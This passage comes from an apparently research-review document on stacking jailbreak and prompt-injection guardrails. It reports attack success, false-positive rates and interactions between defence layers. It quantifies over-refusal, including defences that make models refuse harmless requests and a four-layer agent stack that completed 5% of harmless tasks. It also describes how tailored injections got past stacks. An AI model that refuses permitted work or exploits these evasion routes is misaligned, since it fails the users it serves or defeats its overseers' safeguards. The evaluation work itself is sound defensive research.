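| Efficiency | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, both on inputs | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |

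The smallest stack harmed ordinary answers most, so the choice of guards mattered more here than their number. The stack that blocked the most, at 98.2%, checked inputs with WildGuard instead of gpt-oss-safeguard, but its utility loss was 14.3%.

The self-reminder contributes more to the security stack than its results alone suggest. Used by itself, it cut ASR by only 18.1%, and SequentialBreak still succeeded on 96% of requests on Vicuna, partly because 36 attempts are enough to beat a defence that only makes each attempt less likely to work. When the input and output guards were already blocking most attempts, adding the reminder cut SequentialBreak's success rate from 19% to 5%, although ReNeLLM's rose slightly.

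Luo and Han then tested the three stacks on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, few of which overlapped with the original 100. They measured the false positive rate (FPR) on 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. The undefended models answered all 250.

| Target and stack | ASR reduction | Utility | FPR |
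|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, security | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, utility | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, efficiency | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, security | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, utility | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, efficiency | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

Percentage reductions can mislead when an attack rarely works without a defence. On GPT-5.4-mini, the utility and efficiency stacks have similar average reductions, 92.3% and 90.4%, even though the efficiency stack let through 43 of the 200 requests with ReNeLLM. The utility stack let through only one request with DSN and two with SequentialBreak. DSN had succeeded on only four requests without a defence, so the one that still got through counts as a 75% reduction and lowers the utility stack's average.

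On Gemini, SequentialBreak still succeeded between 13% and 16.5% of the time against every stack. The output guards' main weakness therefore carried over to this newer model, along with most of the protection.

CASCADE's design limits how far its rankings apply. It excludes multi-turn attacks, which were the hardest for single guardrails in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their success on undefended models, so they could have excluded an attack that is mediocre in general but good at evading guard models. They also optimised each stage separately before combining them, so they could have missed two configurations that look poor alone but might work well together. They left out the strongest commercial models because attacks hardly ever succeeded against them in pilot runs.

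### Using the same filter twice

An easy way to build a stack is to run one guardrail on both prompts and answers. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters against ten attacks on 417 harmful requests. Five checked both the prompt and the answer, while GradSafe checked only the prompt. A filter's pass rate is the share of attacks it never flags.

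The next table shows results for the original Llama Guard around Vicuna-7B, on five attacks that each succeeded at least 64% of the time without a filter. The fourth column is the product of the two separate pass rates.

| Attack | Passes the input check | Passes the output check | Passes both, if independent | Passes both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 24% | 17% | 4% | 9% |
| PAIR | 18% | 21% | 4% | 8% |
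| TAP | 16% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| DrAttack | 41% | 45% | 18% | 26% |
| ReNeLLM | 14% | 5% | 1% | 5% |

The second check helped against most of these attacks, but about twice as many AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP attacks got past both checks as would have if the checks failed independently. For ReNeLLM, the output check alone did as well as both together. These pass rates are not attack success rates, because Vicuna simply refused some of the attacks that passed, and an output check isn't meant to flag refusals.

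Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested, and that earlier studies may have overestimated the danger by attacking models without filters. The second point is fair, but the first needs qualifying because Prompt Guard, which caught almost every attack, also flagged every harmless request in the test. Without Prompt Guard, the conclusion depends mainly on OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model used as a filter. It let through less than 10% of attacks in nearly every test and flagged 14% of harmless requests, compared with 6% for Llama Guard.

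Xin and colleagues did not test different filters together. Even if at least one filter catches each attack, a company would have to run every filter to benefit from them all, and accept the false positives of each.

### What an output stage catches after a strong input stage

GuardrailAgent, which stores known jailbreaks and learns from those it misses, uses different designs for its input and output stages. Chang and colleagues, who built it, used their set of confirmed ChatGLM3 jailbreaks to measure how much the output stage adds.

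The input stage missed 13.7% of these jailbreaks. The output stage caught 15.9% of those misses, which raised total detection from 86.3% to 88.5%. Llama Guard 4's output check caught a similar share of its input check's misses but raised total detection by more, because its input check had missed three times as many jailbreaks.

Gaining those two points takes considerably more time and money. For a prompt that passes the input stage, the output stage adds an average of 3.6 seconds to the 6.8 already spent and raises the cost from $0.006 to $0.009. But the output stage also supplies the feedback that the input stage learns from, and in the test that started from an empty store, this feedback contributed far more than the output stage's own blocks. These results come from the developers' own tests on weak targets, so an outside team would need to confirm that the balance is similar elsewhere.

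### Better detection or just stricter blocking?

A stack usually blocks more harmless requests than a single guardrail, so some of its apparent benefit may come from being stricter. A single guardrail could also be made stricter by lowering its threshold. Karne (2026) tested this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* by comparing single guardrails and stacks at the same false positive rate.

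Karne used a language model to write 647 harmful requests, each in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same aim. Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. Two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful for 86% of those 344 requests.

The seven monitors used with Gemma were four text guards and three detectors that read its internal state. Karne measured false positives on 10,000 harmless requests from real chatbot users.

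| Monitors | FPR | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor (gpt-oss-safeguard) | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair, each with its own 1% threshold | 1.8% | 108 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard with a lower threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair with averaged scores | 1% | 133 |
| All seven | 1% | 184 |

The best pair prevents 45 misses, but 37 of them can be prevented without a second monitor, by lowering gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold until it flags as many harmless requests as the pair does. At a total FPR of 1%, all seven pairs in which either monitor could block did worse than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, probably because keeping the total at 1% required stricter thresholds and the weaker monitors' false positives took up part of that 1%. Averaging two monitors' scores helped for only one of the 21 possible pairs.

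All the monitors, whether they read text or Gemma's internal state, were more likely to miss indirect requests that Gemma answered than ones it refused. Each caught the refused requests between 1.1 and 6.4 times as often. Karne traced this to Gemma and the monitors both relying on blunt wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne left the text of indirect requests unchanged but shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activity in the direction that blunt wording normally would, and the share of requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%.

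Retraining a single guard helped more than stacking guards. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three forms. On requests not used in training, the retrained guard caught 89% of the indirect ones that Gemma answered, up from 24%, with its threshold still set for a 1% FPR on ordinary requests. However, its false alarm rate on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process, rose from 0.4% to 9.4%.

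Luo and Han did not hold the false positive rate fixed, so stricter blocking could account for some of the gains in CASCADE. The difference in test material probably matters too. Luo and Han's five attacks disguise a request in very different ways, so different guards can be better at catching different attacks. Karne's requests all use polite indirectness as their disguise, so a second monitor can add less.

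### When defences change the model's own behaviour

The combinations so far consist mostly of separate checks. Other defences make the target model itself more likely to refuse, and these combine differently. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they would comply with a request and calculated the probability of a refusal. They compared this probability for harmful and harmless requests, with and without each defence, and found two patterns.

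Some defences cause a *safety shift*, making the model more likely to refuse all requests, whether harmful or harmless. Safety reminders and safety training mostly work this way. Others improve *harmfulness discrimination*, widening the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, for example by having the model state the intention behind a request before answering it. If a model refuses 30% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a safety shift might raise these rates to 50% and 30%, while better discrimination might change them to 50% and 8%.

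Long and colleagues tested combinations on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images as well as text. The table gives results for the smaller version. MOSSBench is the harder test of whether a combination lets harmless requests through, because its harmless requests look suspicious.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
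|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Example refusals (shift) | 15% | 97% | 37% | 95% |
| Safety training (shift) | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Example refusals and safety training | 60% | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| Responsibility reminder (shift) | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Stated intention (discrimination) | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Reminder and stated intention | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |

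On MM-SafetyBench, example refusals and safety training together stopped 60% of harmful requests, compared with the 32% expected if their misses were independent. A likely reason is that each defence moves the model part of the way towards refusing. If a request starts with a 30% refusal probability and each defence adds 15 points, one defence raises it to only 45%, but both raise it to 60%. Separate guardrails that each give only a yes-or-no verdict can't combine in this way.

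The same effect can also make the model refuse harmless requests. On MOSSBench, the two defences together refused 23% of harmless requests, compared with 5% and 12% separately. With a shift and better discrimination combined, the model still answered 97% of harmless requests on MM-SafetyBench, but 86% on MOSSBench. With two discrimination methods combined, stated intention and an image caption, it answered about 98% of harmless requests, but the combination stopped hardly any more harmful requests than the methods did separately.

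The distinction therefore helps predict what a combination will do, but mixing the two types does not guarantee a good balance. Long and colleagues found the same two patterns in a text-only test on Llama-3.1-8B. They did not test external filters. They counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a phrase such as "I am sorry", so unhelpful answers without such a phrase counted as compliance.

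## How one defence can disrupt another

A developer can predict how a stack of defences will behave from tests of its individual layers only if each layer works the same way when the others are present. Layers that only give a verdict on the prompt, without changing its text, meet this condition. If any one layer's verdict is enough to block a prompt, adding another such layer can't let through a fixed prompt that the others already block, so attack success falls or stays the same.

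A layer that rewrites the prompt offers no such guarantee, because every later layer, including the target model, works on different text. Chatbot developers use such layers. In *NeMo Guardrails*, a toolkit for adding guardrails to chatbots, an input check can either reject a prompt or alter it, for example to mask private data. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails*, a guide for developers, recommends running independent checks at the same time, but running them one after another if an input check changes the text, because otherwise the result can depend on which check finishes first. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, treats every defence as an operation on text and lets users chain several in a list, so users have to choose the order.

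### Two prompt changes in two orders

Luo and Han measured the effect of order in their CASCADE tests by combining the self-reminder template with in-context defence, which adds ten example refusals. Order mattered most for the Adaptive attack on GPT-3.5, which succeeded in 92.7% of attempts with no defence. The last column of the table shows this attack's success rate per attempt.

| Prompt changes | Average ASR reduction | Change in utility | Adaptive on GPT-3.5, per attempt |
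|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% | 80.4% |
| Example refusals | 12.1% | −1.5% | 86.7% |
| Self-reminder, then example refusals | 21.9% | −9.7% | 37.9% |
| Example refusals, then self-reminder | 30.5% | −13.9% | 2.9% |

Neither the reminder nor the examples did much against this attack alone, but together they nearly stopped it, provided the reminder was added last. Luo and Han don't explain why, but the order presumably matters because a reminder added last surrounds both the examples and the user's prompt.

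About two thirds of the gap between the two orders comes from this attack on this model. Without it, the average reductions would be 21.9% and 25.2%. On Vicuna, with either order, the same attack succeeded on at least 99% of requests within 15 attempts.

The more protective order also did more damage to ordinary answers. Both orders reduced utility by more than the sum of the losses from each change on its own. Some of the extra protection may therefore come from the model becoming worse at answering anything.

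Changing the prompt can also affect guards that read the answer. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, both checking outputs, cut attack success by 83.7% on average, and adding the self-reminder to the prompt left that average unchanged. But results for individual attacks changed in both directions. On GPT-3.5, DSN's success rate fell from 11% to 2%, while ReNeLLM's rose from 9% to 15%. Each figure is based on only 100 requests, so some of this could be chance. The reminder did help in the larger security stack, so its value depends on which other layers are present.

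### An unexplained rise in attack success

Wang and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against ActorAttack. SmoothLLM takes a vote among the target's answers to randomly altered copies of a prompt. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 22.7% with no defence to 89.3% with SmoothLLM on Llama-3-8B, and from 23.8% to 87.7% on Vicuna-13B. ActorAttack uses the same 600 prompts every time, so sampling error can't explain a change this large.

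If the result is real, SmoothLLM interfered with the target's own safety training, which is part of every stack of defences. The cause is not established. Wang and colleagues suggest that random character changes help mainly against optimised suffixes. That could explain why SmoothLLM failed to help, but not why it made the attack almost four times as successful.

Perhaps the changes make harmful text harder for the target to recognise. Long and colleagues found a small effect of this kind when they swapped characters in requests to LLaVA-1.5. The smaller version's refusal rate for harmful requests in one benchmark fell from 6% to 1%, but the larger version refused slightly more than before. Both changes were far smaller than the one for ActorAttack.

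A measurement error is also possible. SmoothLLM's ASR on ActorAttack is identical to its guardrail pass rate (PGR) on both models. If these figures are correct, every answer it allowed received the judge's top score for harm, whereas fewer than a quarter of the attacks got that score without a defence. For X-Teaming on Vicuna, SmoothLLM's ASR is 98% and its PGR is 97%, which is impossible under the benchmark's definitions because an attack can succeed only if the guardrail lets it through. Someone would need to inspect the altered prompts and the answers to find out what happened.

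### Stacked defences around an agent

*DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how one defence layer interferes with the next in AI agents that use tools to read files, send messages and make payments. The attacks are prompt injections hidden in content the agent reads, so the user is honest, unlike in a jailbreak. The failure rates therefore don't apply to jailbreak guardrails, but the text recorded at each step shows how one defence can disrupt another.

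The team tested 13 defences in 66 configurations: no defence, each defence alone, and 52 stacks of two to four defences. The stacks were five four-layer combinations and every two- or three-layer subset of them. The team ran each configuration on 40 harmless tasks and 240 times under attack, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did exactly what the attacker wanted.

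The most closely examined stack has four layers. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, PromptArmor neutralises suspicious passages, TaskShield checks each action the agent proposes, and CommandSans removes text that looks like a command. A simpler stack combines Delimiters, which put marks around outside content, with ToolFilter, which limits the tools the agent can use. The last column counts attacked runs in which the attack succeeded or the agent used any tool that can change something, such as a file or calendar.

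| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | ASR | Attacked runs with a state-changing action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 53.9% |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 47.9% |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 50.0% | 0.0% | 27.4% |
| All four layers | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The four-layer stack had an ASR of zero, but it completed only two of the 40 harmless tasks. In 240 attacked runs, the agent never used a tool that could change anything. Many legitimate tasks in the test require such tools, so the zero in the last column is a sign that the agent had stopped working for its user as well as for the attacker.

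A weak agent can get the same scores with no defence. Chen and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B as the agent. Without a defence, it completed 5% of the harmless tasks, had an ASR of 0% and took no state-changing actions under attack, often because it wrote a plan in prose when the system needed a properly formatted tool call. They therefore left it out of the main comparison.

The collapse of the four-layer stack was partly specific to Gemini. The stack did just as badly with Gemini on a larger sample of tasks, but agents using it completed 47.5% of harmless tasks with Qwen-Max and 50.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both rates are still about 30 percentage points lower than those of the same agents without defences.

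### Failures that no single layer would cause

Each defence alone makes the agent fail some tasks, so a stack would complete fewer tasks even if its layers never interfered with one another. The agent failed 13 of the 40 tasks with Spotlighting alone and 11 with CommandSans alone. If these were 24 different tasks, the agent would still complete 16 with both defences, but it completed only eight. The agent's behaviour varies from run to run, which could account for a few of the eight extra failures, but a loss this large suggests that the two defences together also cause failures that neither causes alone.

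To find out how, Chen and colleagues examined the 38 tasks that the four-layer stack failed. They compared the record of each failure with records of the same task under the single defences and smaller stacks. In 18 cases, the layers' restrictions blocked the task only in combination. In another 12, an earlier layer had changed or removed something that a later one needed. Together, these 30 interaction failures make up 79% of the total. Six failures came from a single defence, and two were unclear. Three of the researchers assigned the labels by discussion. The team had chosen this stack because it performed so badly, so the share of interaction failures may be much lower in other stacks.

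In one failure, the agent looked up a file whose identifier was "3", and Spotlighting treated the identifier as untrusted text and attached its eight-character marker. The agent then passed the marked identifier to the tool that adds text to files, which found no such file. The task succeeded once the researchers exempted file identifiers from marking.

Changing CommandSans instead would not have helped. It normally leaves plain numbers alone, but it does not treat "3" with a marker attached as a plain number. In a test with two other identifiers, telling CommandSans to skip identifiers made no difference because it could not recognise them with markers attached.

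Another task asked the agent to copy a file's title, "Help me", into a second file. The title has seven characters, and CommandSans ignores anything shorter than eight. With Spotlighting first, the steps were:

1. Spotlighting added a marker after each word, which lengthened the title to 23 characters.
2. The title was now long enough for CommandSans to examine, and CommandSans removed "Help" as a command.
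3. The agent wrote " me" into the second file, with the space still in front.

When the researchers reversed the order, CommandSans skipped the short title before Spotlighting marked it. The agent then copied "Help me" correctly in the first run and in three repeats. Neither defence has an obvious fault here, but the error arises because Spotlighting changes the length of the text and CommandSans uses length to select which text to process.

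Chen and colleagues sort the interaction failures into three types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information loss | A later layer or the agent no longer has the original wording or evidence | A paraphraser rewords a message that the user wanted sent exactly as written |
| Incompatible order | An earlier change affects whether or how a later layer acts | The "Help me" title |
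| Too broad a scope | A defence changes text that it should leave alone | The file identifier; a cleaner that deletes another defence's markers |

Used alone, CommandSans reduced the ASR from 13.3% to 8.8%. But when the researchers added it to Delimiters and ToolFilter, successful attacks rose from one to eight out of 240, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 77.5% to 50%, because CommandSans removed some of the markers that identified outside text for the agent. A version that cleaned only the text between the markers had no successful attacks. The counts are small, but they show an extra defence weakening a stack, which can't happen when layers only vote on a fixed prompt.

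### Repairing a stack or removing a layer

The researchers repaired the four-layer stack by changing how text passes from one layer to the next, while keeping the layers' order and blocking rules the same. The repaired stack recorded where each piece of cleaned text came from, including its place in the surrounding data. Completion of harmless tasks rose from 5% to 35%, and the ASR stayed at 0%. The agent again took state-changing actions in 12.5% of attacked runs, as one would expect once it was working.

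With the repaired stack, the agent still completed far fewer harmless tasks than the 80% it completed without defences. Leaving out CommandSans worked better. With the other three layers, the agent completed 57.5% of the harmless tasks, and one attack in 240 succeeded. This kind of repair also can't reverse some losses, because a record of where text came from can't restore words that a cleaner has deleted.

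Chen and colleagues turned their findings into eleven rules, such as keeping the user's original request available at every decision. They then had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repair six two-layer stacks that they hadn't used to write the rules. Task completion rose from 66.7% to 100% when Codex had the rules, and to 85.4% when it had only the defences' source code. Without the rules, Codex also reduced one stack's completion rate from 100% to 71.4%. Each stack had only eight harmless tasks. No attack succeeded in the scored runs even before the repairs, so the test shows an improvement in usefulness but not in security.

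### Attacks written for the whole stack

All these results come from fixed attacks. The team also wrote injections for three of the stacks, using knowledge of the defences and their order, and ran 100 attacks against each. They then repeated each stack's attacks on an agent with no defences.

| Stack | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, tailored attacks | Same tailored attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
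| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 11% | 44% |
| All four layers | 0.0% | 8% | 14% |

The four-layer stack made the agent almost useless and still let through 8% of tailored attacks, the same share as the simple pair. However, the two were tested on different sets of attacks, and with 100 runs each, the true rates could differ by several points. TaskShield with CommandSans achieved the largest reduction on its own set of attacks, stopping three quarters of those that worked on the undefended agent.

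Under tailored attacks, 39% of the four-layer stack's runs included a successful attack or a state-changing action, compared with none under the fixed attacks. The stack's perfect score against the fixed attacks probably depended on the agent doing nothing.

In a smaller test, a language model searched for injections. It knew the order of the defences, saw the results of its earlier attempts, and had up to five tries per task. It beat each of the three stacks on one task out of eight or ten, often by hiding the attacker's aim in ordinary data, such as changed billing details. The researchers used only tasks that the agent could complete with every stack when there was no attack, so that a stack would not be counted as secure just because it stopped the agent from working.

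The injection that beat the four-layer stack failed when Chen and colleagues replayed it on the undefended agent. They explain that the search had fitted the injection to the text as the defences altered it. This single case could be luck, but it raises the possibility that a stack creates vulnerabilities that the undefended agent doesn't have.

### What could happen in a chatbot

The most common visible failure in the four-layer stack can't occur in a chatbot that only writes text, because it has no file identifiers to corrupt and no tool calls to get wrong. It can occur once the chatbot can search the web or edit documents. The other failures can occur even in a text-only chatbot, because they require only a layer that changes text and a later one that reads it.

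One defence could remove information that the model or another defence needs. If an input layer paraphrases each prompt, a user who asks for a sentence to be proofread may get corrections to a different sentence. The paraphrase could also remove the wording that a filter such as Prompt Guard uses to recognise known jailbreaks, while leaving the harmful request intact. An output guard that reads the prompt together with the answer would then judge the answer against the paraphrase instead of the user's original prompt.

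The "Help me" failure depends on a length limit, and chat guardrails have length limits too, such as Prompt Guard's 512 tokens. If a reminder or a set of example refusals is added before the filter runs, it could push part of the user's prompt past that limit, unless the developer has set the filter to read long prompts in pieces. None of the jailbreak studies has tested this.

Added text might also distract a guard without exceeding any limit. In the household-robot tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 missed 40.0% of dangerous instructions when it read the text alone and 54.5% when it also received the robot's camera image. EMBGuard's miss rate rose from 33.1% to 64.1%. The team suggests that a picture of an ordinary room makes the whole input look harmless. A few added sentences of safety advice are very different from a photograph, so this result is only a reason to test guards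 on prompts that other defences have modified.

A defence can also make a chatbot look secure by breaking it. Judges usually count an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful and detailed, so a defence that garbles every answer will lower the attack success rate (ASR). Failed tasks reveal this problem in an agent test, but a chat test needs to measure the quality of ordinary answers alongside the ASR, as in CASCADE. Counting refusals would miss answers that are useless but don't refuse the request.

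Developers can prevent some of this interference by running checks that don't alter the prompt on the original version, before other layers change it, and by giving output guards the original prompt as well. This doesn't work for detectors that read the target model's internal state, such as the probes in Alotaibi and colleagues' seven-layer stack, because the target model processes the modified prompt.

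## What stacking costs legitimate users

Each layer of a stack blocks some harmless requests, even when the layers don't interfere with one another. The fourth premise of the argument for stacking is that users can tolerate the total number of harmless requests blocked.

### How false positives add up

Suppose a stack has three guardrails that each block 1% of harmless requests, and any one of them can block. If they all block the same requests, the stack's false positive rate (FPR) is 1%. If no two ever block the same request, it is 3%. If their errors are independent, a harmless request gets past all three with probability 0.99³, so the rate is:

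1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

When guardrails tend to flag the same requests, adding a second one blocks fewer additional harmless requests, but it also catches fewer additional harmful ones. Karne measured both effects with seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of real users' harmless requests. Any two together flagged between 1.5% and 1.9% of these requests, whereas they would have flagged 1.99% if their errors were independent. The table shows three pairs that include WildGuard, which on its own missed 177 of the 344 harmful requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly.

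| WildGuard paired with | FPR of the pair | Missed by the other monitor alone | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 1.5% | 245 | 166 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.8% | 321 | 175 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 1.8% | 153 | 108 |

Qwen3Guard adds few false positives but catches few of the harmful requests that WildGuard misses. Llama Guard 3 adds as many false positives as gpt-oss-safeguard but catches only two of the requests WildGuard misses. Two guardrails can therefore flag different harmless requests while missing mostly the same harmful ones.

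Interactions between layers can raise the total further. The seven-layer stack around Vicuna refused 83% of harmless requests, while its defences refused 60% between them when tested separately.

### Any flag, a majority or a second check

A stack can block a request when any guardrail flags it, or only when a majority do. It can also use a second guardrail to check whatever the first one flags. The table compares these rules for guardrails that each flag 1% of harmless requests and miss 10% of attacks, assuming independent errors. The last two columns apply the rates to a million requests, of which 100 are attacks.

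| Rule | FPR | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guardrail | 1% | 10% | 10,000 | 90 |
| Any of three | 2.97% | 0.1% | 29,700 | 99.9 |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% | 300 | 97 |
| Second guardrail must confirm | 0.01% | 19% | 100 | 81 |

A stack with an FPR of about 3% blocks roughly 30,000 harmless requests and stops at most 100 attacks, so no more than one block in 300 stops an attack. Moving from one guardrail to three stops about ten more attacks and blocks 19,700 more harmless requests, or nearly 2,000 for each extra attack stopped. That trade-off may be reasonable if the attackers want help with a biological weapon, but it is hardly reasonable if they want insults.

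The majority rule blocks few harmless requests only if the guardrails seldom flag the same ones, as they would if their errors were independent. In Karne's results, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard each flag 1% of harmless requests and at least one flags 1.8%, so both flag the same 0.2%. That is twenty times the 0.01% expected from independent errors. Requiring both to flag a request would also miss about 222 of the 344 harmful requests (177 + 153 − 108), compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

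*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) gives a formula for the false positives of a vote. It presents AEGIS, a detector of prompt injections that combines votes from several layers inside a model. If each of n voters flags at most a share β of harmless inputs, and the system blocks when a share q of them agree, then for independent voters:

combined FPR ≤ exp(−2n(q − β)²)

If each voter wrongly flags 10% of harmless inputs (β) and half the votes are enough to block an input (q), the limit on the combined false-positive rate is 4.1% for ten voters and 0.17% for twenty. Each voter can therefore flag inputs more readily and catch more attacks. But if the voters all flag the same harmless inputs, the combined rate stays at 10% however many voters there are. The limit is also too far above the actual rate to be useful for a small stack. For three voters and a two-thirds majority, the formula gives a limit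 of 14.6%, but the exact rate for independent voters is 2.8%.

A majority vote also loses the benefit of specialised guardrails, because it lets through any attack that only one guardrail in three detects. The perplexity filter in the CASCADE tests, for example, was valuable because it caught optimised suffixes that Prompt Guard missed.

Requiring a second check before blocking a request has a similar weakness, because the second guardrail can pass an attack that the first one correctly flagged. But the second check runs only on requests the first one flags, about 10,000 in the example, so it can use a slow and expensive model. The developer can also set both checks to flag more requests. If each flagged 5% of harmless requests and missed 3% of attacks, and their errors were independent, the pair would block 0.25% of harmless requests and miss 5.9% of attacks. Both rates would be lower than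 those of the single guardrail in the table.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

False positives fall unevenly on users. Someone asking for a cake recipe may never be blocked, while a nurse asking about overdoses or an engineer asking about malware may be blocked every day. Suppose a guardrail blocks 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of harmless requests that look dangerous. If one harmless request in fifty looks dangerous, the overall false positive rate is 1.4%, which hides the much higher rate for requests that look dangerous.

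Testing on AlpacaEval's everyday instructions hides the problem in the same way, whereas OR-Bench and XSTest measure it directly. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the direct version of SelfDefend had the highest FPR on OR-Bench, at 22.1%. They suggest that this guardrail takes too little account of the context of the passages it flags.

Guardrails blocked fewer legitimate prompts when they checked the answer as well as the prompt. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of OR-Bench prompts as an input filter, but under 5% when it also checked the target model's response. Llama Guard and GuardReasoner improved in the same way. The answer can clarify an ambiguous prompt, for instance by showing that a question about killing a process is about a computer.

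Defences that encourage the target to refuse can do much worse on such prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that Vicuna refused 86% of OR-Bench prompts when given a refusal-encouraging prompt, up from 16% without any defence.

These rates don't predict how many requests a company would block, because OR-Bench is a collection of deliberately difficult cases. To estimate that number, the company would also need to know how often its own users send such requests.

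Training a guardrail on harmless prompts that look dangerous, to reduce false alarms, can weaken its detection of harmful ones. Karne's retrained Qwen3Guard, for example, wrongly flagged 9.4% of XSTest prompts. Adding 1,350 OR-Bench prompts labelled as safe to its training data lowered this only to 8.3%, while average detection on 24 unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts fell from 55% to 44%, about the same as before any retraining. Many OR-Bench prompts approach a dangerous subject indirectly, as many jailbreaks do, so the guard apparently learned to treat that style as safe.

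Karne got better results by adding harmless requests with alarming words, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions, and penalising the guard for changing its earlier scores on harmless text. The FPR on XSTest fell to 4.8%, and the guard still caught 88% of the indirect harmful requests that Gemma answered. But the share of persuasively worded requests it caught on the unfamiliar sets fell from 36% to 23%.

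### When the users change

As the tests of MTK showed, a threshold set on one harmless dataset may not suit another. Karne found the same problem between two collections of real chatbot conversations. Monitors set to flag 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M. One difference between the collections is language. 46% of the prompts Karne took from WildChat were in English, compared with 79% of those from LMSYS.

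These errors add up in a stack. If three independent guardrails each drift from blocking 1% of harmless requests to blocking 3%, the share blocked by the stack rises from 2.97% to 8.7%. Resetting the thresholds blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more attacks through. When Karne reset them to flag 1% of LMSYS prompts, WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 harmful requests, up from 177, and Qwen3Guard missed 330, up from 245.

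The false positive rate can shift much more when the new requests resemble attacks. The middle-layer probe around Vicuna, set to block about 1% of general instructions, blocked 15% of the OR-Bench prompts. A developer therefore has to check false positives on requests from actual users, and again when the service reaches new users or languages.

### Delay and memory

Guardrails also delay responses to harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues found that the perplexity filter, Llama Guard, SelfDefend and Prompt Guard added almost no delay to these prompts, and most of the others added less than half a second. Gradient Cuff and GuardReasoner, which generates written reasoning, added the most.

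Checking the answer produced fewer false positives than checking the prompt, but it took longer for the same guard model. Running a stack's checks at the same time limits the wait to roughly that of the slowest check, if there is enough hardware to run them all.

Memory use is harder to reduce, because each separate guard model needs its own memory. GuardReasoner used the most graphics memory in the benchmark, while SmoothLLM, Gradient Cuff and Prompt Guard added almost none. A method that needs little memory can still be slow, as Gradient Cuff was.

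Wang and colleagues scored guardrails by giving equal weight to attack success, guardrail pass rate, delay, memory use and false positive rate. Prompt Guard came first, although it let through more than half of the attacks. GuardReasoner, used as an input filter, had the lowest attack success rate but came last. Few companies are likely to value low memory use as highly as security, so the ranking would suit few of them.

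### Four memory defences with no attacker

Some stacks do less damage than the four-layer one that left an agent almost unable to work. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences against memory poisoning in ordinary use. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text that an agent stores in its long-term memory and later treats as fact.

The agent read 750 turns from five long conversations and then answered 255 questions about them. Nobody had planted an attack, so every block was a false alarm. Bhowmik ran each set-up three times, and the false-alarm counts below are totals across those runs.

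| Defence | What it does | False alarms | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Searches each turn for typical attack phrases | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Provenance check | Blocks turns that didn't come from the user | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | A language model judges each turn | 9 of 2,250 turns | 1.5% |
| Reranker | A language model judges each memory the agent retrieves | 169 of 7,650 memories | 3.0% |
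| All four | | 9 of 2,250 turns, 101 of 7,650 memories | 4.5% |

The number of tokens the stack added was the sum of what each layer added, and Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy. But the provenance check couldn't have blocked anything, because the dataset doesn't record where a turn came from and the test treated every turn as the user's. Sanitisation was never triggered either, so only two of the four layers did anything.

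Small error rates still added up. The agent retrieved ten memories for each question, and the reranker alone withheld 2.2% of them. If the errors had been independent, about 20% of questions would have lost at least one memory. The actual figure was 14.9%, because the errors clustered in certain questions.

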